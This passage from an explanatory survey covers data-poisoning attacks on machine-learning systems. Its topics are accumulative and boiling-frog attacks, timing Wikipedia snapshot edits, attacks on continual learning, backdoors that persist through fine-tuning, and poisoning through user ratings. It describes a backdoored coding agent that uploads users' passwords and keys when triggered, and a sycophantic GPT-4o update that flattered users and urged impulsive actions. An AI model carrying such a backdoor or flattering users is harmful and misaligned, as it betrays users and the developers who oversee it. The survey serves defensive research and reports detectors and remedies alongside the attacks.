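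The learning rate sets the speed of the attack but does not appear in either formula. The attack takes a number of steps proportional to the number of input features divided by the learning rate, about 50 in most of the experiments. Halving the rate roughly doubles both the time the attacker needs and the time the student needs to recover afterwards. It does not change the final result of a permanent attack on large batches.

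Greedy attacks came close to clairvoyant ones in these experiments but were weak in Zhang and colleagues' work, because "greedy" means something different in each paper. Both attackers look only one step ahead, but Margiotta and colleagues multiply the benefit at that step by about 50 to stand in for all the later steps. This corrects the short-sightedness that weakened Zhang and colleagues' attacker, and it needs much less computation than planning.

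The analysis so far assumes that the attacker can change every label. If they control only a fraction ρ of each large batch, the formula becomes d = 1/(C/ρ + 1). With 5 percent of the labels and C = 1, d falls from 0.5 to about 0.05. In large batches d also equals ρ × a, so reaching the threshold with 5 percent of the labels would take a = 10, or labels ten times as far from the truth as the attacker's target. A system that accepts only yes-or-no labels cannot receive such labels. This result is consistent with how averages work, since an attacker's share of the weight cannot exceed their share of the data.

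Margiotta and colleagues tested the theory on image classifiers trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s or cats from dogs. In every case, accuracy collapsed beyond a critical attack strength, and smaller batches again helped the attacker. The larger networks updated only their last layer, as is common when a developer adapts a pretrained model. The clean data did not drift over time, and none of the models had a defence.

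### Preparing a model to break

The attacks described so far usually degrade a model gradually, which gives a monitor time to react. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that hides the damage until the last step. The attacker first alters the training data so that the model stays accurate but becomes fragile, then breaks it with a single further batch.

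The mechanism depends on gradients, the directions in which small parameter changes raise the model's error most steeply. One training step on a batch changes the error on test data by approximately

−η × (gradient on the test data · gradient on the batch).

In an unpoisoned model, the two gradients usually point in similar directions, so their product is positive and the error falls. The preparatory alterations are meant to preserve accuracy while making this product strongly negative for one particular later batch. An ordinary training step on that batch then increases the error, even if the batch is clean.

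Pang and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-18, a small image classifier by today's standards, using CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They simulated two ways of updating the model. In online learning, the attacker alters pictures. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on their own data and send back only parameter updates, which the attacker alters.

| Simulation | Accuracy before final batch | Accuracy after |
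|---|---|---|
| Federated, harmful batch without preparation | 83.4% | 72.1% |
| Federated, 1,000 preparatory steps, then a clean batch | 82.1% | 27.7% |
| Online, harmful batch without preparation | 83.4% | 80.5% |
| Online, preparation, then a harmful batch | 81.2% | 70.1% |

The fall to 27.7 percent comes from the federated simulation, where an attacker can send almost any numbers. Altering pictures had a much smaller effect, even though the attacker in the last row changed every picture in each preparatory batch by up to a tenth of the brightness range. When the attacker could alter only 10 percent of the pictures, the final step caused a drop of 2 to 6 points.

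The attacker also needs detailed knowledge, including the model's parameters at each step and the contents of the final batch. An ordinary user of a commercial service knows neither, although they might supply part of that batch. A participant in federated learning does receive the model. Pang and colleagues show that if the server limits only the combined update, a single participant who knows what the others will send can cancel out all their updates by sending one very large update.

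They tested two kinds of defence. One, gradient clipping, limits the size of an update, and the table's figures for the federated case already include a loose limit of 10. The same prepared attack left the model at 69.5 percent accuracy with a limit of 1, and at 81.0 percent with a limit of 0.1. Clipping therefore works if it is tight enough, but it also slows ordinary learning. The stronger versions of the attack still reduced accuracy to 76.6 percent under the tightest limit.

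The other defence Pang and colleagues tried was anomaly detection, which they tested only on altered pictures. Four standard detectors gave the preparatory pictures less suspicious scores than they gave pictures from a direct attack. The paper reports the scores but not how many pictures each detector would have caught at a given false-alarm rate, so it is hard to say how much protection an operator would lose.

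A test before release, like the one in Cursor's five-hour loop, would easily catch a model whose accuracy had fallen to 28 percent. The operator could then keep the previous version. But that version would already be fragile, and its accuracy record would not show when the preparation began. To be safe, the operator would have to restore a copy from before the attack, or at least discard the suspect data and train on different batches.

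### The boiling frog

An older attack required patience from the attacker instead of detailed knowledge of the model. In the late 2000s, researchers studied detectors that monitored traffic volumes across a large network using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which data varies most. The detectors treated traffic that fit those directions as normal and raised an alarm when too much of it didn't fit. An attacker who plans to flood one route can first send varying amounts of junk traffic along it. The extra variation pulls one of the "normal" directions towards that route, so the detector may miss the later flood.

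In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested ways of poisoning such a detector and developed a defence. A detector trained on clean traffic missed 4 percent of attacks. Adding junk that increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 4 percent doubled the miss rate, and a 10 percent increase raised it to 24 percent. Here too, attackers did better if they could see the traffic where the route began and add more junk when it was already heavy.

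The "boiling frog" version spreads the junk over several weekly retrainings. The attacker starts with a little and adds slightly more each week, after the detector has learned to treat the previous week's level as normal. Increasing the junk by 5 percent a week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50 percent chance of evading detection.

The boiling frog attack and the accumulative attack both use early data to prepare the model for later data, but they leave different traces. The accumulative attack keeps accuracy steady and then destroys it in one training step. The boiling frog attack never needs a sudden change in the training data, and the detector keeps working for other routes. It resembles Kloft and Laskov's attack on a moving centre, in which each accepted point shifts the boundary for the next. Comparing each week with the one before would show growth of 5 percent, which might be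 ordinary. Comparing it with a fixed reference from three weeks earlier would show 16 percent, although legitimate traffic can also grow that fast.

### Edits just before a snapshot

Timing matters most when a developer copies a page at one moment and keeps only that version. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied this weakness in Wikipedia. Anyone can edit most articles, and volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers usually train on official snapshots, not on the live site. A malicious edit that is in place when the snapshot process reaches the article stays in that snapshot, even if a volunteer removes it from the site a minute later.

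At the time, the English Wikipedia made snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked through the articles in numerical order, and the whole job took nearly a day. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, published live progress reports, and the pace hardly changed from one snapshot to the next. An attacker could therefore predict when the process would reach an article:

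predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time it reached the article last time − start of last snapshot).

Snapshots do not record when each article was copied, but Carlini and colleagues estimated this by checking which edits each snapshot contained. They calculated that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour of the copy, on average. They also found that about 32 percent of the edits that volunteers undid over 18 months had stayed up for more than an hour.

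An attacker has to edit a Wikipedia article shortly before the snapshot captures it, because a later edit misses the snapshot and an earlier one gives volunteers time to undo it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, with the best timing, 6.5 percent of malicious edits would get into the English snapshot, and they describe this figure as the share of articles that an attacker could poison. Across 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent. Smaller editions were often more exposed because their snapshots finished sooner and ran more predictably.

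The estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5 percent of Wikipedia is cautious in that it allows only one attempt per article and, wherever the copying time was uncertain, assumes the value that was worse for the attacker. But it was not tested with real edits, and the paper acknowledges that account bans and limits on editing speed would stop anyone from poisoning that much of Wikipedia at once. An attacker interested in one person or product would need only a few articles.

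The figure also measures access to the data, not an effect on a model. Wikipedia supplied about 1.5 percent of the Pile, an open collection of training text. If all articles were the same length, an attacker who replaced every exposed article would control about 0.1 percent of that collection. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which much smaller shares were enough for some targeted attacks, but they did not train a language model on poisoned articles.

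How long the poison lasts depends on how the developer updates the model and its training data. A later snapshot normally contains the corrected article, so a model retrained from scratch on it would not learn the malicious text. A model that is only fine-tuned on newer text might retain some of what it learned from the old snapshot, and anyone who keeps using that snapshot will still have the malicious edit in their data.

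One of two remedies that Carlini and colleagues propose is for Wikimedia to copy articles in random order, so that an attacker would not know when to edit an article. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so a random order spread over 24 hours would protect about 90 percent of articles from a single edit at a random time. An attacker with Sybil accounts could weaken this protection by repeating the edit after each removal.

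The more thorough remedy is to delay the snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Extending the review period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits that volunteers undo from 50 to 90 percent. A day's delay would make a twice-monthly snapshot only slightly less current. Neither remedy helps much with articles that few people watch, or with edits that look harmless to a human reader.

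Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper appeared. The best-documented change since then is to image datasets, many of which list only web addresses, so each developer has to download the pictures. Whoever owns an address when a developer downloads the picture controls what the developer receives. Carlini and colleagues found that $60 a year would buy enough expired domains to control 0.01 percent of one such dataset, LAION-400M. After they reported this, the maintainers of six datasets published hashes, short codes that developers can use to check whether a file has changed.

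Hashes block this attack completely, but they also reject harmless changes. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million pictures were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of them matched the original files. Hashes are even less suitable for an encyclopedia, since they would reject every correction along with the vandalism.

More recent work considers attackers who do not need precise timing. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf et al., 2026) examines propaganda as a route into the web text that language models learn from. If nobody removes the text, the next crawl can collect it.

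## Attacks that make a neural network forget earlier tasks

A neural network that trains only on new data can lose abilities it learned from old data, even when nobody has tampered with the data. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. If a network learns to tell cats from dogs and then trains only on ships and lorries, the later training changes parameters that the first task relied on, and the new data contains no cats or dogs to change them back.

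Continual learning trains one model on a sequence of tasks or batches, usually without full access to earlier data. Its methods limit how much new data can overwrite what the model learned earlier, but an attacker can often still damage performance on older tasks by poisoning the data for the newest one.

### Penalties and replay

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from 2017, discourages changes to the parameters that earlier tasks need most. In the general form that Liu and Ditzler (2023) give in *PACOL*, training minimises

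error on the new task + s × Σ Iᵢ(θᵢ − old θᵢ)².

Here θᵢ is one of the model's parameters, old θᵢ is its value before the new task, and s is the strength of the penalty. Iᵢ estimates the parameter's importance to earlier tasks. EWC bases this estimate on how sharply the error on those tasks changes with the parameter. Synaptic intelligence (SI) uses the same kind of penalty but estimates importance differently.

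With a single parameter, the penalty turns out to be a forgetting factor. Suppose the new task's error is (θ − y)², so that the new data alone would set θ to y. The minimum is then at

new θ = (sI × old θ + y)/(sI + 1).

If sI is 9, the parameter's new value is 90 percent of its old value plus 10 percent of y. If earlier tasks don't depend on the parameter, sI is 0 and the new task alone determines its value. EWC gives each parameter its own forgetting factor, which applies once per task instead of once per data point.

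Replay instead mixes old examples into the new training data. Some systems store a small sample of real examples. Others avoid storing data by training a second network to generate imitations, a method called generative replay. In the version Liu and Ditzler test, the new data gets a weight of one half in the second task, one third in the third, and so on. Each task should then count equally if the imitations are accurate.

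### Damage that nobody measures

An operator who has deleted the old data cannot test the model on it. Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* that the operator may then judge each update only by its accuracy on the newest task. An attack that ruins accuracy on an older task but not on the newest one would go unnoticed. Storing a few hundred test examples per task would let the operator detect many of these attacks, but privacy rules may forbid keeping even those.

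Han and colleagues demonstrated the problem on small networks trained on five tasks made from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In the main experiment, each task scrambled the pixels in a different fixed order. Their attacker is powerful, with access to the model after four tasks and to the training data for all five. The attacker poisons every image in the fifth task by adding noise of limited size.

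To choose the noise, the attacker simulates the fifth round of training, measures the error on one older task, and adjusts the noise to increase that error. A second term in the calculation keeps the model's answers on the other older tasks close to what they were.

Accuracy on the first task fell from 90.3 to 60.1 percent with EWC and from 91.0 to 51.9 percent with SI. Accuracy on the fifth task stayed at about 96 percent, so the operator would have seen nothing wrong. The attack made EWC less accurate on the first task than an ordinary network with no protection against forgetting, which scored 80.6 percent when trained on clean data.

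The attack was much less effective when each task was to tell two digits apart. In one case, it reduced accuracy on the targeted task from 82.4 to 77.7 percent, while random noise alone reduced it to 79.2 percent.

### Poisoning a few percent of later tasks

Liu and Ditzler's attacker also targets the first of five tasks but needs far less data, poisoning only 1 to 5 percent of the training data in the fourth and fifth tasks. The simplest method is label flipping, in which the attacker adds mislabeled images from the first task to the training data for those two tasks.

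Mislabelled images from an old task are fairly easy to notice. Liu and Ditzler's attack, PACOL, instead uses correctly labelled images from the new task. It alters their pixels slightly so that training on each image changes the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on a mislabelled old image would. In the strongest version, the attacker knows the model's parameters and has the first task's data. In the weakest, the attacker has only similar data and a substitute model with a different design.

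| Learner and data | First-task accuracy, clean | 5% PACOL, model known | 5% PACOL, model unknown | 5% flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, rotated digits | 63.2% | 55.7% | 59.6% | 33.0% |
| SI, rotated digits | 54.5% | 42.4% | 47.0% | 21.4% |
| Generative replay, rotated digits | 93.3% | 83.4% | 87.0% | 16.5% |
| Generative replay, pairs of digits | 87.1% | 65.7% | 63.7% | 4.3% |
| Generative replay, pairs of house-number digits | 71.0% | 59.8% | 58.8% | 14.7% |

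Random guessing between two digits would be right half the time, so a model that scores 4.3 percent has forgotten the right labels and learned the wrong ones. The attacks did much less damage on pairs of object classes from CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 78.3 to 71.9 percent with 3 percent flipped labels.

Flipped labels hurt generative replay the most, although it is meant to prevent forgetting. A likely reason is that the previous version of the model usually labels the generated images used for replay. Once the poisoned fourth task has corrupted that model, replay during the fifth task trains the next version on wrong labels.

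Liu and Ditzler also tested filters that discard suspicious images. On a simple task with two digits, a filter that removed the 5 percent of images furthest from their class average caught 98 percent of the flipped images but only 8 percent of PACOL's, compared with the roughly 5 percent that random removal would have caught. But on photographs, a filter that looked for outliers among the network's internal features caught 58 percent of PACOL's images.

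### The same poison in sequence and all at once

These experiments show that a poisoned new task can damage an old one, but not how much of the damage comes from learning the tasks in sequence. Measuring that requires training one model on the tasks in sequence and another on all of them together, using the same poison. Han and colleagues compared their attack only with clean data and random noise. Liu and Ditzler write that label flipping does significantly more damage in continual learning than in ordinary training, but they report no experiment comparing the two.

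Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*. They also assume a more realistic attacker, who controls the data for one task but cannot see the model or any other task. The attacker poisons the data with ordinary image blur and leaves every label correct.

In the "bait" attack, the attacker blurs every image in half of the task's classes and leaves the other classes sharp. The network can then tell the two groups apart by their blur instead of learning what the objects look like. The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each, when the attacker poisons the third task. The sequential model used learning without forgetting (LwF), which penalises changes in the model's answers instead of its parameters.

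| Training | Tasks 1 and 2 | Poisoned task | Tasks 4 and 5 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, clean | 93.4% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| All at once, poisoned | 93.8% | 46.2% | 92.7% | 83.8% |
| In sequence, clean | 62.3% | 50.2% | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| In sequence, poisoned | 43.8% | 41.9% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

The poisoned task lost far more accuracy when the model trained on all tasks at once than when it learned them in sequence. But the damage from training on everything at once stayed within that task, because clean images of the other classes kept correcting the model throughout training. When the model learned the tasks in sequence, the damage spread to earlier and later tasks.

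The comparison is imperfect because the sequential model was much less accurate even without the attack. With EWC, the clean model had already forgotten so much that it scored only 18.2 percent overall, and the same attack reduced this to 14.8 percent.

The attacker also needs to poison most of a batch. On CIFAR-100, poisoning half of one update (a ten-class task), or 5 percent of all the training data, cut overall accuracy from 48.8 to 39.9 percent. The attack was much less effective when the attacker blurred 80 percent of the images in the chosen classes instead of all of them.

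In one experiment, making the penalty against forgetting ten times stronger reduced the accuracy loss on later tasks from 12.6 to 7.4 points but increased it on earlier tasks from 3.1 to 7.1, probably because the model had more old knowledge left to lose. Storing 2,000 old examples worked better. The bait attack then no longer reduced accuracy on the other CIFAR-10 tasks, though it still did so on the poisoned one. Pawlak and colleagues acknowledge that the stored examples from earlier tasks were all clean. An attacker who had poisoned those tasks might have corrupted some of the examples.

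An operator may struggle to spot the attack from accuracy on the new task, because the test images usually come from the same poisoned source. Pawlak and colleagues instead save a copy of the model before each task and restore it if the training looks suspicious. They check by running the task's images through the old and new models and measuring how far the average output of each layer has moved. The running total of these distances across layers grows faster after a poisoned task than after a clean one. They set the threshold using a clean task near the start of the sequence.

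With the simplest threshold, the detector caught 80 percent of attacks that blurred every class and 60 percent of bait attacks. In the bait tests, it wrongly flagged 2 percent of clean tasks. A stricter threshold caught 80 percent of bait attacks but flagged 20 percent of clean tasks, and after each false alarm the model loses what it learned from that task. All the clean tasks came from CIFAR-100, so the error rate under genuine drift could be higher.

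### What penalties can guarantee

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask when a model that resists change can still learn the right answer. After each task, their learner chooses the parameters w that minimise

average error on the new task + ½(w − old w)ᵀH(w − old w).

The matrix H sets how strongly the learner resists change in each direction, and the operator can choose a different H for every task. When H is diagonal, the second term is a penalty like EWC's. The attacker knows the current model and the new data.

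Hu and Duan classify attacks by what happens as the number of tasks, T, grows:

- A frequent attack poisons a fixed proportion of tasks, while an infrequent one poisons only a fixed number, however long the sequence.
- An unbounded attack can make alterations whose average squared size grows at least in proportion to T. In a bounded attack, that size grows more slowly than T or not at all.
- A shifting attack moves the average of the data, while a non-shifting one adds noise that averages zero.

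A defence succeeds if the model's excess error, meaning its error beyond that of the best possible model, shrinks to zero as T grows.

| Frequency | Size | Shifts the average? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee possible |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee possible |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | Error shrinks to zero with a check on updates |
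| Frequent | Bounded | No | Error shrinks to zero, faster with a suitable H |

The last result is the least surprising, since bounded noise that averages to zero cancels out over many tasks. The attacker does best by concentrating the noise where the model is most sensitive, and Hu and Duan's choice of H evens out that sensitivity. Averaging fails if the noise is unbounded, because combining T tasks divides the variance of the noise by T at best, and an attacker can cancel that benefit by increasing the variance in proportion to T.

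### Why steady shifts look like drift

The impossibility proof for shifting attacks needs only one parameter. As with EWC, each update keeps a fraction c of the old value and takes the rest from the new task. Suppose the attacker shifts every task's data by the same amount, Δ. After T tasks, the expected error is

Δ + (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_T) × (initial error − Δ).

If the product of the c's shrinks to zero, the model forgets its initial error but ends up wrong by Δ. Otherwise, it never fully forgets its initial error, even without an attack. The operator cannot avoid both outcomes by choosing different c's.

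No type of learner could tell the attack from genuine drift using the data alone, because honest data would look the same if the true value had moved by Δ. The same is true of the staged parcel-fee reports described earlier.

The damage can be small even without a guarantee. The proof assumes that the attacker poisons every task. If the attacker shifts only a random 5 percent of tasks and c stays constant, the same calculation gives an expected error of 5 percent of Δ. This error never reaches zero, but it may be tolerable if Δ is small. A learner outside Hu and Duan's framework could also use the clean majority, for instance by taking the median of many tasks instead of an average.

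### Comparing two consecutive updates

Infrequent attacks are easier to detect because the poisoned tasks stand out from their neighbours. But a detector that rejects unusually large updates can preserve the damage from earlier poisoning, because a clean task also causes a large update when it corrects that damage.

Hu and Duan solve this by combining the last two updates so that the model's earlier state cancels out. With one parameter and a constant c, the calculation is

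latest update − c × previous update = (1 − c) × (latest task's value − previous task's value).

Suppose c is 0.9, the true value is 0 and earlier poison has pushed the model to 5. Two clean tasks move it to 4.5 and then to 4.05. These updates of −0.5 and −0.45 might look suspicious, but the score is −0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0. If the next task is poisoned, with a value of 10, the model moves up by 0.595 and the score rises to 1.

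The full method does the same with matrices. It raises an alarm when the score is much larger than its recent average, then discards the last two updates, because one cannot tell from the score which task was poisoned.

Hu and Duan tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each split into 100 tasks of 500 images, with ten randomly chosen tasks poisoned. The check caught every attack. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model, while ordinary EWC learned more slowly. But the CIFAR-100 attack was very large. It added 10 to each of the 768 numbers describing each image, for a squared size of about 38 million per task, compared with a limit of 2,000 in their experiment with bounded noise.

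This check also detects randomly scattered attacks more easily than a burst. The score depends on the difference between neighbouring tasks, so a run of tasks with the same shift stands out only at its beginning and end. The published procedure also appears to leave the first task after an alarm unchecked, because the operator has discarded the model needed for the comparison. A long enough run might therefore get past the check.

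The mathematical guarantee covers linear regression with one fixed true answer, an attacker who alters only labels, and tasks that keep providing enough information. If the attacker poisons K of T tasks, the bound on the final error grows with K²/T, so doubling the number of poisoned tasks requires a sequence four times as long to keep the same bound. The guarantee also relies on an H that grows as data accumulates, which weights the full history equally. A learner with a constant c below 1 would never reach zero error, even on clean data, because it always gives noticeable weight to the noise in the newest task.

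Eventual convergence also does not limit the harm while a burst is active. For noise of any distribution, the alarm threshold is √(T/ε) times the typical clean score, where T is the number of tasks and ε is the accepted chance of a false alarm anywhere in the sequence. With 100 tasks and ε at 5 percent, that is about 45 times the typical score. Hu and Duan prove a much tighter threshold for noise that rarely takes extreme values. An attack just below either threshold still affects the model immediately, and users are exposed to that model until the effect fades, which the theorem guarantees only over a long enough sequence.

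### Whether backdoors survive later tasks

To be useful later, a backdoor has to survive training on clean data. A backdoor with a rare trigger can last for millions of data points in a linear model, as calculated earlier, but neural networks often forget backdoors much sooner.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) planted three existing types of backdoor in the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks. In the example they traced, the backdoors stopped working at the second, third and fourth tasks. The network's attention had gradually shifted from the trigger, a small patch in the corner of the picture, to the animal's face.

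They then designed backdoors to last by embedding them in the parts of the network that mattered most to the poisoned task. These parts changed little during later tasks. Across several datasets and continual-learning methods, the new backdoors usually worked about 90 percent of the time. But the attacker had to tamper with the training code or control the training of one whole task, so someone who can only add data could not carry out this attack.

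Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, studied attackers who plant a backdoor in a language model before releasing it for others to fine-tune. Existing backdoors lost 50 to 70 percent of their effectiveness after several rounds of clean training. The researchers designed an attack that chose trigger words so that learning the backdoor and learning the legitimate task changed the model's parameters in similar directions. In one test, clean training on the same task cut an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100 to 70 percent but left the new one at 100 percent. They also found that methods designed to prevent forgetting helped backdoors survive, because these methods preserve whatever the model has learned, including the backdoor.

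*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for coding agents. A comment in a program's source code triggers the backdoor, which makes the agent upload a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The attacker supplies the starting model, and an unsuspecting developer trains it further on clean data. This is realistic, since Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, another company's model.

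The developer first fine-tuned the model on successful examples of programming work, then applied reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

| Model size (parameters) | Backdoor | Success after fine-tuning | Success after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | Reinforced | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | Reinforced | 74% | 76% |
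| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | Reinforced | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoors worked every time before the developer trained the model. Fine-tuning removed most of their effect, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what remained. For the reinforced version, the attacker trained the model further before release to strengthen the backdoor and make it more compatible with ordinary fine-tuning. Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so differences of one or two points between the last two columns mean little.

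Even 7 percent could be enough for an attacker who can place the trigger in many files, because the agent only has to leak the passwords once. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, the backdoor never activated on the clean inputs, so ordinary use probably wouldn't reveal it.

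## Language models that learn from their users

Chatbot users have far less power than someone who supplies a developer's starting model. They can type messages and, in many products, rate the answers. If a company trains on those messages or ratings, its users can indirectly change the model for everybody.

### Tay and the sycophantic update

Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked to people on Twitter, on 23 March 2016. *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that two days later Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, was "deeply sorry" for Tay's offensive tweets. According to a case study in PromptRiskDB, a database of attacks on AI systems, Tay used its Twitter conversations as training data, and a coordinated group fed it racist language, partly through a "repeat after me" function.

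Lee did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported only that many people believed Tay learned the phrases it repeated. A bot can repeat a sentence without any change to its parameters, so some of the offensive tweets may not have involved poisoning. The case is good evidence that hostile users will organise quickly, but weak evidence about recency weighting, because the public accounts don't show how much Tay learned or whether new messages counted for more than old ones.

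On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that unintentionally made it noticeably sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

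The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is that each may have contributed to sycophancy once they were combined. The feedback change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

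The role of fresher data is much less clear, because OpenAI doesn't say what the data was or what effect it had. In its first statement, the company blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback", meaning users' immediate reactions to an answer rather than their satisfaction over a longer period. This is different from recency weighting, because a thumbs-up from a year ago is still short-term feedback.

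A change in how OpenAI used feedback altered GPT-4o's behaviour for everyone, and pre-release tests did not prevent it. The ratings came from ordinary users, and nobody was attacking the model.

### From a thumbs-up to a changed parameter

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Meta researchers, gives an unusually complete description of how a rating can change a model. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart emoji to an answer. The researchers log each conversation with a label of 1 if the answer received a heart and 0 if it didn't. Only about 0.1 percent of answers receive a heart.

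The researchers then built a training set of 1 million examples, raising the proportion with hearts to 10 percent, a hundred times the natural rate. They used this set to train a reward model, a separate network that estimates how likely an answer is to receive a heart.

The reward model then helps train the chatbot. For each prompt, the chatbot generates four answers, and training makes the highest-scoring one more likely. Other reward models score helpfulness and safety on their own sets of prompts, and a penalty limits how far the chatbot drifts from its starting point. Finally, the company compares the new version with the old one in an A/B test.

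Some developers leave out the reward model and train the chatbot directly on ratings. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) does something similar with single answers that users have marked good or bad.

Recent feedback gains weight mainly when a company selects which feedback to train on. A company that trains each version only on ratings collected since the previous version uses a sliding window. Cursor's five-hour loop is an extreme example. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so such a window would have covered a couple of months, but OpenAI doesn't say how old its ratings were.

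How long a poisoned rating matters depends on which model the next update starts from. OpenAI says its post-training starts from a pretrained base model, then applies fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If every update starts from the base model, an old rating directly affects the new version only if the company uses that rating again. The poison could also survive indirectly, because existing models write some of the ideal answers that OpenAI uses for fine-tuning.

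Selection also gives an attacker an advantage unrelated to age. Most users never rate anything, so someone who rates every answer has disproportionate influence. Suppose Meta's 100,000 hearts came from 100 million answers. An attacker who supplied 1,000 of those hearts would have rated 0.001 percent of the answers but control 1 percent of the hearts.

Later steps dilute that influence. In Meta's "moderate" version, hearts had a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In the A/B test, which used at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose 9.7 percent. With triple the weight on hearts, they rose 28 percent, but helpfulness fell further. Too much weight on hearts could also make the chatbot end answers with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

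A reward model gives some protection even if it scores the attacker's answer highly, because the chatbot has to generate that answer during training before the score can have any effect. If the chatbot generates it once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of it appearing at least once in four attempts is 0.4 percent.

Release tests are less helpful when they rely on the same feedback as training. Across ten earlier models, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests, so Meta's Han and colleagues recommend using it to help decide which models to release. A poisoned reward model would tend to give high scores to the behaviour that the poison had caused. They also recommend separate checks for factual accuracy, helpfulness and safety. They kept adversarial examples in the training data and relied on the safety reward to stop hearts from discouraging valid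 refusals. However, a safety reward might not penalise a false claim about a product.

OpenAI's tests had a similar weakness. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had helped train the sycophantic model, and its results suggested that users liked the model. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it.

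### Voting on a coin flip

As with Cursor's loop, an ordinary user can vote only on answers the model writes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) shows how to get around this limit.

One attack tries to make a model accept that a fictional animal called a wag exists. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin. On heads, it should reply that the wag is an animal from the African jungle, and on tails that it is not a recognised species. The attacker upvotes the false answer and downvotes the true one. A stronger version adds the question "What is a Wag?" to the end of the prompt, so that training links the false answer to the question.

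The attacker needs the model to give the false answer some of the time, but not always. Let p be the probability of the false answer. If p is zero, the attacker never gets a chance to upvote it, and if p is 1, an upvote has nothing left to increase. In a simple model with two possible answers, the average effect of upvoting the false answer whenever it appears is proportional to

p(1 − p),

which is largest when p is one half. At 1 percent the effect is about 25 times smaller. In tests, the coin-flip prompts produced the false answer 43 percent of the time with GPT-5, 47 percent with Qwen 2.5-7B and 68 percent with Zephyr-7B-beta. Hillel and colleagues used GPT-5 only to check that the prompt worked and did not poison it.

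In their main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr, a small open model, on 2,000 rated examples using KTO, and they cross-checked the results on Qwen. The attacker supplied 200 of the examples (10 percent), and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. The researchers then tested the model without the coin flip, asking it to choose between a true and a false statement.

Before training, the model chose the false statement about fictional entities 5 percent of the time. The basic attack raised this to 51 percent, and the version with the added question to 65 percent. An attacker who could write false answers directly into the training data raised it to 97 percent. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

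Each question had two options, so a model that guessed would pick the false answer 50 percent of the time. The ordinary attacker therefore turned a model that was nearly always right into one that was roughly guessing or leaning towards the false answer. Fake financial news worked better, raising the rate at which the model chose the false answer from 34 to 80.7 percent.

The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, of which 10 to 40 percent were poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about both fictional entities and financial news. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16 percent of its answers were false. The privileged attacker reached 93 percent in open-ended tests, so the training method can implant false claims. The ordinary user's attack seems to fall short because what the model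 learns from the coin-flip prompts doesn't carry over well to plain questions.

Insecure code was the exception. Hillel and colleagues upvoted Python code that turned off the check that a program is talking to the right server. With the standard 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote this flaw into 60 percent of its solutions. The researchers suggest that strengthening something a model already knows how to do is easier than replacing what it knows with a new fact.

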